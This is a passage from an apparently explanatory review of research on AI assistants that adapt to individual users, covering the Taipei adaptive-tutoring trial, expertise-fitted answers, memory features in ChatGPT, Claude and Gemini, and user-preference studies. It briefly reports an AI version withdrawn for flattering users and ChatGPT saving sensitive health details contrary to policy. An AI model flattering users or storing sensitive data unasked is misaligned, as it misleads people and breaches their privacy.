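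Its alternative starts with plain observations, such as "asked for a rewrite, then rejected it as pretentious". A language model groups observations that conflict or form a pattern, and infers a motive from each group. It then groups those inferences and repeats the process, drawing broader conclusions at each level. One observation can belong to several groups. If someone juggles administrative tasks and volunteers for extra work, the model may infer that they take on too much. If the same person has important work unfinished, it may also infer that they are using the administrative tasks to put that work off.

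Behaviour alone cannot show what someone wants, as Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out, so the language model making these inferences has to rely on its own assumptions about why people do things. People who rated the inferences found them much deeper than those of the General User Model (1.17 against −0.37 on a scale from −3 to 3), but somewhat less accurate (1.30 against 1.72).

The researchers then observed 12 people's computer use for at least four days and proposed actions that an assistant could take for them. In 140 ratings covering 35 tasks, participants judged that the actions based on inferred motives addressed their underlying needs significantly better, with no loss of immediate usefulness. This is encouraging, but a proposal that sounds perceptive can still turn out badly. For example, if an assistant infers that a student values learning, it might schedule study time instead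 of finishing the homework. The student may approve at first but resent the choice when the homework is due.

### When to use personal knowledge

As the flight example showed, knowledge about a user is useful only when it could change what the assistant does. Retrieving it also takes time, and irrelevant memories can make an answer worse.

Westhäußer and colleagues' system applies a version of this rule by skipping the search for straightforward factual questions. But the right answer to a simple question can still depend on who asks it, as with Shin and colleagues' simulated user who always wanted driving times. The rule in *Behavior Latticing* is closer to the principle because it is based on how much knowledge of the user would change the response. However, a language model has to estimate this before seeing that knowledge, so it can miss a connection that only the memory would reveal.

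### Adaptive practice in ten Taipei schools

The strongest trial tested adaptation to what people knew and measured what they learned. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a five-month Python course for students from ten high schools in Taipei. All students watched the same lectures and could use the same chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o and had instructions to give hints rather than answers.

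Each of the ten modules had 40 practice problems at four levels of difficulty, and homework usually required 15 of them. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the students to a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem. Both groups had to solve each problem before moving on and complete at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems per module. The course ended with a two-hour paper exam, taken without devices and marked by external graders.

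Of the 1,047 students who enrolled, Chung and colleagues analysed 770. Those with the fixed order averaged 31.8 out of 100, and those with the adaptive order averaged 3.6 marks more. The difference is 0.156 standard deviations, or 0.150 after adjusting for students' backgrounds, and both figures are statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.15 standard deviations would take a student from the 50th percentile to the 56th.

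### How the algorithm chose problems

The algorithm measures understanding by the number of serious attempts, *S*, that a student would need to solve a standard problem. Fewer attempts mean better understanding. Three numbers describe each student in each module:

- *c*₂ is the number of attempts the student will still need after mastering the material.
- *c*₁ is how many more attempts than that the student needs at the start.
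- τ is how fast the student learns.

Difficulty, *a*, runs from 0 for an easy problem to 3 for a very hard one. After each problem, the algorithm updates *S* to

*c*₂ + (*S* − *c*₂) × e^(−τ(1.2 + *a*)).

For example, suppose a student needs five attempts at first, will eventually need one, and has a τ of 0.2. An easy problem lowers *S* from 5 to 4.1, and a very hard one to 2.7. The formula assumes that harder problems teach more. Chung and colleagues designed it by hand to match patterns in a pilot study.

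The algorithm cannot observe the three numbers directly, so it infers them from how many attempts the student makes. A language model reads the successive versions of the student's code and counts a new version as an attempt only if it changes how the program works, which excludes typo corrections.

The algorithm, called a particle filter, keeps a list of possible students drawn from records of earlier learners and gives each one a probability. After every problem, it raises the probability of the students who would have been likely to make the observed number of attempts and lowers the rest. Suppose the list contains only two equally likely students, a slow learner with a τ of 0.1 and a fast learner with a τ of 0.5, who both start at five attempts and end at one. If the real student solves an easy problem in two attempts, the probability of the fast learner rises from 50% to about 63%. The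 flight assistant updated its belief in the same way after a cheap booking.

Fifteen problems leave little time to learn about a student from scratch, so another model predicts at the start of each module whether the student will be fast or slow. It uses data from the student's earlier work, including a language model's rating of how productively the student talked to the chatbot.

To choose a problem, the algorithm simulates 50 possible futures, each ten problems long, for each of the four difficulty levels. It scores each future by how well the difficulty matches the student's skill, picks the level with the best average score, and repeats the process after the student solves the problem. In the example above, the ideal problem is easy while the student needs more than 3.4 attempts, and very hard once the student needs 1.8 or fewer. The researchers set these thresholds from their own theory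 of good practice, which only the exam could test.

### Who was counted

Of the 277 excluded students, 94 did not take the exam, and the organisers flagged 29 for cheating, all in one classroom where there had been a misunderstanding about the rules. The researchers had registered both of these exclusions in advance. They also excluded 154 final-year students, which their registered rules did not cover. These students took a shortened course, and delays meant the algorithm started working only about halfway through it.

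| Students | Number | Gain in standard deviations | Significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 770 | 0.156 | Yes |
| Including final-year students | 924 | 0.116 | No |
| Beginners in Python | 411 | 0.215 | Yes |
| Some experience of Python | 299 | 0.008 | No |

The reason for leaving out the final-year students is credible, since they could not benefit from an algorithm that wasn't running. But the main result is significant only without them. The exclusions did not obviously favour either group, as they removed 26.7% of the students with the fixed order and 26.2% of those with the adaptive order.

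The gain appeared almost entirely among beginners. This makes sense if a fixed order suits the typical student and moves too fast or too slowly for others. However, the difference between beginners and experienced students was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066), so the trial only suggests that beginners benefit more.

### Why scores rose

Both groups completed almost the same number of problems, but students with the adaptive order spent more time and made more attempts. Chung and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They found that time and attempts could each account for nearly all of the gain, and concluded that the adaptive order worked by keeping students engaged.

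That conclusion is less secure than the gain itself. The researchers randomised the order of the problems but not how long students worked, and students who work longer may do better in exams for other reasons. Chung and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate that a correlation of about 0.3 between the unmeasured causes of effort and of exam scores would reduce the estimated indirect effect to zero. At the start of the course, 43.5% of the students with the adaptive order said they were taking it to learn skills for the AI era, compared with 32.0% of the others. Adjusting for motivation barely changed the overall gain, but the short survey used to measure it is a crude guide to how hard students are prepared to work.

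More attempts also don't necessarily mean more enthusiasm. The algorithm gave students harder problems on average, and harder problems take more attempts. In the algorithm's model, students of the same skill need four times as many attempts for a very hard problem as for an easy one.

A harder fixed order might therefore have helped everyone just as much. Chung and colleagues tested this possibility with data from 28 students in the pilot study, who had received problems of random difficulty. Harder problems had no statistically significant effect overall and seemed to help mainly students with Python experience. In the main trial, however, the students who gained were beginners, which counts against this explanation. But 28 students are too few to rule it out, and the estimated effect of harder problems was positive.

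A better test would give some students sequences that the algorithm chose for other students. If they did as well as students with their own sequences, the benefit would come from an order that is better for people in general. Shin and colleagues used this kind of control when they gave agents a stranger's history.

The trial also doesn't show how much the chatbot conversations contributed to the algorithm's choices, because it had no adaptive group without them. In simulations, removing the features that came from a language model lowered the average score for matching difficulty to skill only from 0.942 to 0.935.

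### Why "months of schooling" is misleading

Chung and colleagues say that a gain of 0.15 standard deviations is equivalent to six to nine months of schooling by some estimates. They rely on a World Bank framework in which students in high-performing school systems gain 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations a year, so a gain of 0.15 takes half to three quarters of a year. The framework's average for a wider group of countries is 0.15 to 0.21 a year, and at that rate the same exam result would equal about nine to twelve months.

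The conversion treats a standard deviation on one exam as the same amount of learning as a standard deviation on another, but a standard deviation only measures how much a particular group's scores vary on a particular test. Among students who all know roughly the same amount of Python, a small improvement would be a large fraction of a standard deviation. The conversion also implies that reordering the homework in a five-month course would be worth more than five months of school. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the figures may differ between subjects. A gain of 3.6 marks out of 100 is less impressive but easier to interpret.

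### Null results and larger trials

In a second experiment within the Taipei trial, the researchers randomly gave the chatbot one of three teaching styles: encouraging students to discover answers, drilling them with quick feedback, or treating them as fellow learners. The style made no significant difference to exam scores or engagement. This suggests that no style was much better overall, but does not show whether students would have learned more with a style chosen for each of them.

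Chung and colleagues also list 31 earlier comparisons from trials of adaptive teaching. The results depend partly on what the adaptive system had to beat:

| Alternative to the adaptive system | Comparisons | Significant benefit | Mixed or conditional | No significant benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of problems or hints | 12 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| An expert's order, fixed rules or planned difficulty | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
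| Ordinary teaching or practice | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Students' own choice of activities | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Beating a random order is a weak achievement, since no teacher would use one, though two of the studies in the first row also used an expert's order. The second row is closest to the Taipei trial. Only one of the three successes in that row was in test scores, among 265 second-grade pupils, and the others were in the time taken and in how many people finished.

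The five failed trials in that row had between 69 and 212 participants, too few to detect a modest benefit, so they don't contradict the Taipei result. A simple comparison of two equal groups needs about 1,400 students to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.15 standard deviations. With 770 students, the Taipei trial itself had only about a 55% chance of detecting a gain of that size. Trials with such low statistical power reach significance mostly when chance has inflated their estimates, so the true gain could well be smaller than the Taipei estimate.

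Larger trials have had mixed results too. An adaptive algebra course had no significant effect on the test scores of 6,800 pupils in grades 6 to 8, and mixed effects among 18,700 in grades 9 to 12. A learning app in Belize improved English but not mathematics among 1,900 children. These trials compared a whole package, sometimes including training for teachers, with the existing curriculum, so they cannot isolate the effect of adapting to each pupil. Chung and colleagues found some of the 31 comparisons by asking language models to search for studies, then checked them by hand, so the list may be incomplete.

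### Fitting answers to expertise

The Taipei algorithm adapted the problems to each student, but an assistant can also adapt its explanations. *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) asked 40 people, recruited for their backgrounds in chemistry, computer science or business, to research a topic in each field with a chatbot. For every question they typed, participants rated their own expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The chatbot gave an ordinary answer and one written for that level, and participants rated their satisfaction with both. Across 1,270 questions, the average rating was 3.71 out of 5 for the ordinary answers and 4.36 for the adapted ones.

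In that study, the assistant learned each person's level by asking. Park and colleagues also built a system that infers the level from a question's wording and from how the person types it, including pauses and corrections. Experts typed technical terms faster and more evenly than beginners. The system learned from ten of the person's earlier questions, each labelled with the level they had reported. Its estimates were off by an average of 0.40 levels, compared with 0.49 when it used only the wording and 1.16 for the best earlier method.

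The system's advantage over the earlier method is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always guessed "novice" would also have beaten that method. About half of the 1,270 questions came from people who called themselves novices on that topic, and the constant guess would have been off by 0.95 levels on average. Most of the system's accuracy could therefore be achieved without observing how people typed.

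Sixteen of the participants later returned to rate new answers to their questions, which GPT-5.3 had written in three versions:

| Self-reported level | Questions | Ordinary answer | Fitted to reported level | Fitted to inferred level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 291 | 3.60 | 4.08 | 4.02 |
| Beginner | 72 | 3.49 | 4.15 | 3.96 |
| Intermediate | 90 | 3.66 | 3.67 | 3.83 |
| Proficient | 44 | 3.57 | 3.89 | 3.91 |
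| Expert | 25 | 3.52 | 4.28 | 4.12 |

Overall, people liked answers based on inferred expertise about as much as answers based on the expertise they had reported, and they liked both significantly more than the ordinary answers. So the inference saved people a question but didn't give them better answers than asking would have. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a user model was worth at most as much as avoiding the questions it replaced. Choosing one of five levels takes only a moment, but people's expertise varied from question to question, even within one subject, so the assistant would have to ask every time instead of relying on a single profile entry.

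We cannot tell from participants' satisfaction whether they understood more. Novices may enjoy a simple answer that leaves out what they most need to know. Participants in the original study took a short quiz after each task, but they had received both versions of every answer, so the quiz could not show which version taught them more. Park and colleagues note that self-reported expertise can also be wrong. Someone who overestimates their knowledge may be happiest with an answer they only half understand.

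### Three sessions with memory

Mehri and colleagues studied adaptation to preferences, first with simulated users and then with 19 people. In the simulations, memory raised the average success rate of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, from 41.8% to 46.4%. But the simulated users learned nothing from answers that broke their preferences, so ignoring a preference was bound to lower performance. A real person who dislikes long answers can still learn from one.

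The 19 people each worked for about an hour and a half. They solved three problems in succession with an ordinary assistant and three with an assistant that had a memory. Some worked only on coding, and others on a mixture of coding, writing and mathematics. The researchers gave participants a set of preferences about how the assistant should behave, and participants made sure that it complied. The median number of turns in a conversation changed as follows:

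| Tasks and assistant | First session | Third session |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, with memory | 8 | 6 |
| Coding, without memory | 8 | 10 |
| Mixed, with memory | 6 | 4 |
| Mixed, without memory | 8 | 8 |

By the third session, conversations with the memory assistant were four turns shorter in both settings. But in the mixed setting they were already two turns shorter in the first session, when the memory was still empty, so half of the final difference existed before memory could have caused it. With so few participants, differences of this size can easily arise by chance.

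Participants' confidence and satisfaction also rose over the sessions with memory, as did their ratings of how well the assistant followed and remembered their preferences. They described the assistant as more personalised and better at handling vague requests. But they found it less effective when the type of task changed, and said that remembered preferences worked less well than preferences they restated during the session. If an assistant follows "use short paragraphs" less closely from memory than when told, its user types less but gets a worse result.

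The participants were also acting out preferences that were not their own. Someone playing a user who wants key points at the end of an answer will notice when they are missing, but may not care. The study therefore tests whether a memory can store and apply preferences that people express clearly and consistently. Real users are often less clear, and may not correct the assistant at all.

### Comparisons that are still missing

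When an assistant adapts to a preference, such as a liking for short answers, user satisfaction is a reasonable measure of success because it is much of the benefit. But satisfaction is a poor measure of how well an assistant adapts to what people know, because they cannot easily judge what an explanation left out. The Taipei trial avoided this problem by comparing exam results between randomly assigned groups. None of the trials of memory or inferred motives measured whether people made better decisions about something that mattered to them, such as a real trip or purchase.

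None of these trials compared an assistant that builds a user model with one that asks good questions and follows the user's standing instructions. A user who writes "direct flights when I'm with my son" once may get most of the benefit of memory without the assistant having to infer anything. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people an assistant with a memory, an assistant with written instructions, or an assistant whose memory describes somebody else. They would also have to measure the time people spend correcting mistakes and checking what the assistant has stored.

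Such a trial would need to last for months. Mehri and colleagues' study took an hour and a half per person, the one in *Behavior Latticing* observed people for as little as four days, and Westhäußer and colleagues ran a five-day pilot. Preferences such as how to travel with a toddler hardly change in five days, so none of these studies could show whether an assistant notices when a stored preference is out of date.

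## Records and surveys of assistants in everyday use

Records of everyday use can help answer the first question, whether users' preferences differ enough for it to matter that assistants ignore them. If nearly everyone wants the same answers, a good default will serve them.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a request, read answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The site pools the votes into a single ranking. For *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 users and compared each user's ranking with the overall one. These 115 were the only people among 13,383 in a public dataset from 2023 who had cast at least 25 votes.

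Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.43 with Elo, a system from chess that adjusts the ratings after every vote, and only 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry formula, fitted to all of a user's votes at once. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

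### Noise or disagreement

Both figures could be low even if all 115 users had identical tastes. Someone who votes 25 times sees each of the 20 models two or three times on average, and a good model can easily lose twice by chance.

Suppose that everyone agrees, and that the models' true win rates are evenly spaced from 25% to 75%. These rates have a standard deviation of about 0.15. With 2.5 matches per model, luck adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.30 to each win rate that a user's votes produce. The expected correlation between a user's win rates and the true ones is then roughly

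0.15 / √(0.15² + 0.30²) = 0.45.

More votes reduce the error:

| Votes by one user | Matches per model | Expected correlation if everyone agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 25 (the minimum) | 2.5 | 0.45 |
| 59 (about the average) | 5.9 | 0.61 |
| 380 (about the maximum) | 38 | 0.89 |

The table shows that even if users agreed perfectly, the correlations might not be much higher than the 0.43 that Elo gave. The spread of win rates in the table is invented, so it cannot show that the real users agreed.

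The Bradley-Terry correlation of 0.04 is harder to explain. With so few votes, the formula is unstable, because a model that wins all its matches gets a strength with no upper limit. A model of average quality that plays two matches will win both or lose both half of the time. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that the formula gives a lower correlation because it is more sensitive to individual tastes. But both methods used the same votes, and the Elo ratings showed a clear relationship between those votes and the overall ranking. The low correlation therefore probably reflects how the calculation handled sparse data more than what users like.

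The researchers tested whether the average correlations differed from zero. A better test would compare them with the correlations expected if users agreed. The researchers could simulate 115 users who share the overall ranking, give them the same matches as the real users, and let chance affect their votes. If the simulated users also averaged about 0.43, the Elo result would not be evidence that the real users disagree.

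They could also split each person's votes at random into two halves and make a ranking from each. If tastes differ, a person's two rankings should resemble each other more than they resemble other people's. Any one person's rankings would be very noisy, but averaging the comparison over 115 people could still reveal a difference.

Gârbacea and colleagues offer some evidence that the differences are real, because they could partly predict a user's ratings of the models from the topics and style of that user's requests. With Elo ratings, their error was 35% lower than if they had predicted the average rating for everyone. With Bradley-Terry ratings, it was 12% lower. But they tested the predictions on only 18 users and chose the design of each prediction program by how well it did on those same 18, so the real improvement is probably smaller.

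A programmer and a poet may also favour different models because they ask about different topics, even if they would agree about every answer. An assistant can see the topic in the request, so it doesn't need a user model to allow for this. All the models in the dataset are also long out of date, and today's users may disagree more or less than the voters of 2023 did.

### A survey in five countries

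In a much larger study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose their favourite of four answers to each. One answer was a language model's ordinary reply. The researchers selected the other three to express different values, with two at opposite extremes and one in between.

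Most of the requests concerned two dimensions from the World Values Survey, an international study of what people care about. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. For example, a chatbot could console a bereaved user by appealing to their faith or by reminding them that healing takes time. The second dimension runs from economic and physical security to self-expression.

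The researchers scored each choice 0 for the traditional or security-minded answer, 0.5 for the balanced one, and 1 for the secular or self-expressive one. They averaged each person's scores, then had 21 language models answer the same requests and scored their answers in a similar way.

People's scores clustered around the balanced answer in every country, though many scored well to either side. Almost all of the models' English answers were secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring models on both dimensions. The other 59% preferred answers that were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than the models tended to give.

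A large part of this gap is between the models and the typical person. If the typical person likes a balanced answer and the models lean to one side, developers could narrow the gap by moving the default towards the middle. In the theory of pooled preferences, this would correct bad aggregation, and developers would need no information about individuals to do it.

The case for personalisation depends on how much people differ from each other, but chance inflates the spread of their scores. Each person saw about seven requests per dimension, if the two dimensions were equally common. If people had picked at random from the three selected answers, a quarter of them would still have scored at least 0.21 above or below the middle. Some people who appeared to have strong leanings may therefore have had none.

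The study's design also emphasised differences between people. The researchers deliberately made the answers differ in values, and their main analysis left out every choice of the ordinary reply, so people who were happy with that reply had less influence on the result. The study shows that people choose differently when the options express different values, but it is weaker evidence of how often someone asking for travel tips would be dissatisfied with an ordinary answer.

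Zhang and colleagues also found a problem with the training data for personalised assistants. Developers usually run a model several times to generate the answers that people compare. When the researchers did this, a set of four included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time, so people often had no chance to choose either. When they instead asked a model to write four answers with diverse values at once, the rates rose to 60% and 53%. Standard training methods could then learn preferences for all four kinds of values much better. The researchers used this technique to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons.

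### The Office Assistant

Microsoft's Office Assistant was an animated character, most famously a paperclip, that offered help in Office 97. It grew out of Lumière, a research project that Horvitz and others began in 1993. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes both the prototype and the product.

Human experts first played the assistant, watching people work in Excel from another room and typing advice that appeared on a second screen. The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but usually with some uncertainty and sometimes only after a period of confusion. Bad advice caused problems because people took it seriously and tried whatever feature the expert had mentioned. The expert took this as a sign of having guessed correctly and gave more advice of the same kind. With practice, the experts offered advice less readily and began it with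 phrases such as "if you are trying to do x".

The prototype looked for signs that the experts had used, such as a search through several menus, a sudden pause or an undone action. It used these to estimate the probability of each of about 40 problems and, separately, the probability that the user wanted help at that moment. It offered help only when the second probability passed a threshold the user could change. If the user ignored the offer, the window showed an apology and disappeared. The prototype also recorded which tasks the user had mastered.

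Microsoft's product was different in almost all of these respects:

| | Lumière prototype | Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems covered | About 40 in Excel | Up to thousands in each program |
| User's skill | Recorded and updated | Ignored |
| Evidence from actions | Patterns over time | A few recent, simple actions |
| User's typed question | Combined with recent actions | Interpreted without them |
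| Unrequested help | When the user probably wants it | Tips triggered by simple rules |

The product reasoned about probabilities only when the user asked for help. The Office team added the rules that made the character appear with tips. Horvitz writes on his web page about the project that his group had worried this would distract people and had hoped later versions would adopt the group's method.

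The Assistant may have failed because Microsoft removed the user model. This explanation fits the theory, since an assistant that ignores skill will give experts and beginners the same tips, and one that ignores how disruptive an interruption is will interrupt too often. Horvitz's later program LookOut used thresholds for the same reason.

The evidence comes from one product, Microsoft's Office Assistant, which had several possible causes of annoyance. In Microsoft's *More about learning from the past*, a manager on the Office team recalls that reviewers almost universally disliked the Assistant. He suggests that they may have associated it with Microsoft Bob, an earlier product with cartoon helpers, and says the company learned that customers don't necessarily like to be "clowned around with". A better user model would not have fixed that problem, because the cartoon character would still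 have been there. Some people loved the character, though, and were still writing to say so years later.

Others disliked the idea of a program that observed them. Salon (1997) called this a step in an "Orwellian" direction, although Horvitz played down how intelligent the Assistant was. The full prototype would have observed people more closely and kept a lasting record of their skills, so it might have strengthened this complaint.

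The public never used the Lumière prototype, so nobody knows whether it would have been more popular. Horvitz was also defending his own group's design. A fair test would have given some customers the same character with Lumière's rules for when to appear. Even if those rules had helped, much of the benefit could have come from better predicting when people in general welcome an interruption. Only the record of the user's skills and the adjustable threshold depended on the individual.

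One feature that impressed people needed no model of the individual user. Users could type a question in their own words, such as how to send Christmas cards to all their contacts, and the Assistant would find the instructions for mail merge. The manager once helped a woman with this question at the taping of a television interview, and recalls that the answer amazed her.

### What assistants now remember

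Current assistants keep far more information about their users than Lumière did. When OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in April 2024, it consisted of notes the program made during conversations, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, these notes tended to go out of date. Since 2025, a background process has also drawn on the user's past conversations, and in 2026 OpenAI based memory on an improved version of this process. After a trip, the process is supposed to change "going to Singapore in July" to "went to Singapore in July 2026".

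OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved notes, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as sources ChatGPT may draw on, depending on the user's plan and country. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary may leave things out. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but doesn't delete the source. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete it everywhere it appears.

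Claude's memory is on by default for people with free and individual paid plans. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude sorts what it learns by topic into short files that the user can edit. Chats share this memory with Cowork, a product that carries out longer tasks. Claude saves sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics only if the user turns on a setting for them, and it never saves some others, including criminal history and immigration status. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, each project has a separate memory, which should help to keep preferences for one kind of work from affecting another.

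When Google launched Gemini's ability to learn from past chats, it turned the feature on by default (*Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*). Users can also let Gemini draw on other Google services, including their photos, their YouTube history and data saved in Search, Maps and Shopping. Google is introducing a way to turn personalisation off for a single chat. In June, 9to5Google (2026) found that Gemini Live, the spoken version, could also refer to earlier chats.

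These products require different work from their users. A parent who tells Claude about a toddler's allergy must have already allowed it to save health information, or mention the allergy again next time. A ChatGPT user may have to find and remove a fact they never meant to store. Both tasks add back some of the effort that memory is meant to save.

OpenAI has tested whether ChatGPT uses its memory correctly. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's figures:

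| OpenAI's test | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Follows the user's preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Stays accurate as time passes | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The improvements are large, although the 2026 system still failed more than a quarter of the preference tests. The tests check whether ChatGPT applies what it has stored. They don't measure whether people end up with better trips or meals, or how well they would have done by stating the preference themselves.

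### What ChatGPT stored

Under European data protection law, people can request a copy of the data a company holds about them. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed ChatGPT histories that 80 people had obtained and donated. They found 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 people.

Users had explicitly asked for 84 of the entries (4%), and ChatGPT had created the rest without being asked. In a larger set of 7,051 memory updates, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that 4.64% followed a direct command. An earlier OpenAI help page, *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, described saved memories as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember", but other OpenAI documentation said that ChatGPT might save useful details without a request. The current help page says this too.

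The 4% may be slightly too low. Dash and colleagues searched for words such as "remember", "store" and "note that", so they would have missed requests like "from now on, call me Sam". But no plausible number of missed requests would change the overall result much.

They had GPT-4o sort the entries by content:

| Content | Share of entries | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data, as European law defines it | 28% | 91% |
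| Specially protected data, such as health or religion | 7% | 54% |
| Psychological information | 52% | 97% |

OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asked, yet 35% of the people studied had a saved entry about their health. This figure is approximate because it relies on GPT-4o's judgements, which matched those of human reviewers only 74% of the time for personal data and 93% of the time for psychological information.

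The researchers used "psychological information" to mean anything about a person's mental state, from a fear of failure to a wish or a preference, so much of it is less intrusive than the term suggests. Desires, which include preferences and goals, appeared in 73% of these entries, while what the user knew appeared in 7%. ChatGPT's notes were therefore more useful for choosing a hotel than for deciding how much to explain.

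Most entries matched what people had written. GPT-4o classified 77% of them as stated by the user, either directly or in other words, and another 14% as following logically from the conversation. It found weak support for 5% and none for 4%, although some of these may have come from uploaded files that it did not have access to. When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana, which is a sensible guess but could be wrong if the user was choosing music for a friend.

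Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the content came directly from users, but the 77% is a better guide to accuracy. The 84% is the share of words in a memory entry that appear anywhere in the user's history, including earlier memory entries. In a long history, many words will match by chance, and the share falls to 47% when the comparison includes only the message that triggered the entry.

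An accurate record can still be out of date, and checking entries against old messages can't detect this. The study also concerns ChatGPT's saved notes, and OpenAI has since moved to a system that updates its information about the user in the background.

### Whether people want to be remembered

Of the 80 people who donated their histories, 25 had asked ChatGPT at least once to remember, change or forget something. Some people clearly want to control what an assistant remembers, and a request to save a fact is good evidence that the user expects that fact to be useful. The other 55 may have been content to let ChatGPT decide, or may not have known that it was taking notes. Their silence is weak evidence of what they wanted unless they were paying attention.

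The 25 participants may not be typical users. Dash and colleagues recruited them through a website for paid research, and all of them had held at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT and were willing to let strangers read those conversations. People who worry about privacy would be less likely to take part.

Opinion surveys could reach a wider group, but the answers would depend heavily on the wording. People are likely to answer yes to "Would you like to stop repeating yourself?" and no to "Should a company keep notes about your health?", even though both could describe the same feature. A useful survey would specify a fact the assistant would store, who could see it and for how long, and would include typing it again as the alternative. It would also separate preferences the user stated from those the assistant inferred, since someone may welcome a note about an allergy they mentioned but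 object to an inferred one about a fear of failure.

Settings that people have to choose for themselves are stronger evidence of what they want than their answers about a hypothetical feature. When memory is on by default, a large number of users with it on mainly shows that few people change their settings. The number who turn on Claude's memory for sensitive subjects would be better evidence, because each of them has to decide to do so. It would still leave out people who would want the setting but don't know it exists.

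People who want help without having an assistant remember personal details can sometimes rephrase a request. Dash and colleagues trained models to do this automatically, for example by turning "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a request for strategies for quitting. More than 94% of the rewritten requests no longer revealed sensitive information about the user. The researchers checked that the meaning stayed similar, but not whether the answers were as helpful. The new wording of the cannabis request hides that the person is asking for themselves and is struggling, which a good adviser would want to know.

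### Why records of use cannot show a benefit

Suppose a company finds that people who keep memory on are happier with its assistant. Memory may have made them happier, or people who already like the assistant may use it more and so have more reason to keep memory on.

In this invented example, memory has no effect on satisfaction. Whether memory is on or off, 90% of 1,000 frequent users and 60% of 1,000 occasional users are satisfied. The frequent users are twice as likely as the occasional users to keep memory on.

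| | Memory on | Satisfied | Memory off | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent users | 800 | 720 | 200 | 180 |
| Occasional users | 400 | 240 | 600 | 360 |
| Everyone | 1,200 | 960 (80%) | 800 | 540 (68%) |

The company would see a difference of 12 to 13 percentage points that memory did not cause. Comparing frequent users only with other frequent users would remove the difference here. In practice, people also differ in ways that the company doesn't record, such as how much they trust it or how varied their requests are.

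Comparing the same people before and after they get memory has a different weakness, because the underlying model may improve in the same month or users may learn to write better requests. OpenAI's gradual introduction of its new memory doesn't solve the problem either, because paying users in the United States received it first, and they probably differ from people with free accounts elsewhere.

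A company could measure the effect of a new memory system by choosing at random which users get it first. If it did not want to withhold the feature from anyone, it could instead remind a randomly chosen group of users that memory exists. Any later difference between that group and the other users would be due to the reminder. If the reminder worked only by leading people to switch memory on, the company could also estimate the effect of memory on the people who switched it on because of the reminder.

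Even with random assignment, the company would have to choose what to measure. Companies have plenty of data on how long people use an assistant and which answers they approve of, but the travel assistant that kept people browsing longest was the one that left them worse off. OpenAI found in 2025 that approval can mislead too, and withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. To learn whether memory helped the parent, the company would have to ask after the trip how the flight went, and ask the same question of parents whose assistants had remembered nothing.

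## Experiments and incidents in which adapting to users harmed them

Users usually give an answer a thumbs-up after reading it but before acting on it. If they can't yet tell which answer will help them, an assistant that adapts to their approval may not make them better off.

### Plans people like and plans that work

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 126 people. Language models wrote two step-by-step plans for each of 300 maths and trivia questions, without giving away the answers. Participants saw both plans in an interface called Planorama and chose the one they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately. They then followed one of the plans, picked at random, using a calculator or a web search.

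The researchers scored each plan by how often people answered correctly at the first attempt and how long they took, adjusting for differences in skill. The plan that more people preferred was the more helpful one for 52.0% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

These figures probably understate people's judgement a little. Only about seven people followed each plan, so luck affects which plan looks more helpful. Suppose 80% of people would succeed with one plan and 60% with the other. With seven people on each, the better plan would come out ahead 71% of the time and the two would tie 16% of the time. Someone who always knew which plan was better would score about 79%, counting ties as half. The participants' scores are still much closer to chance than to 79%. The comparison was also hard because both plans were usually sound.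 Only seven people failed the study's attention checks, some of which included an obviously wrong plan.

People were about as fast and accurate with the plan they had personally preferred as with the one they had rejected, so learning each person's taste would not have helped. This differs from the problem in the theory of pooled preferences, where individuals know what suits them but averaging their preferences loses that information.

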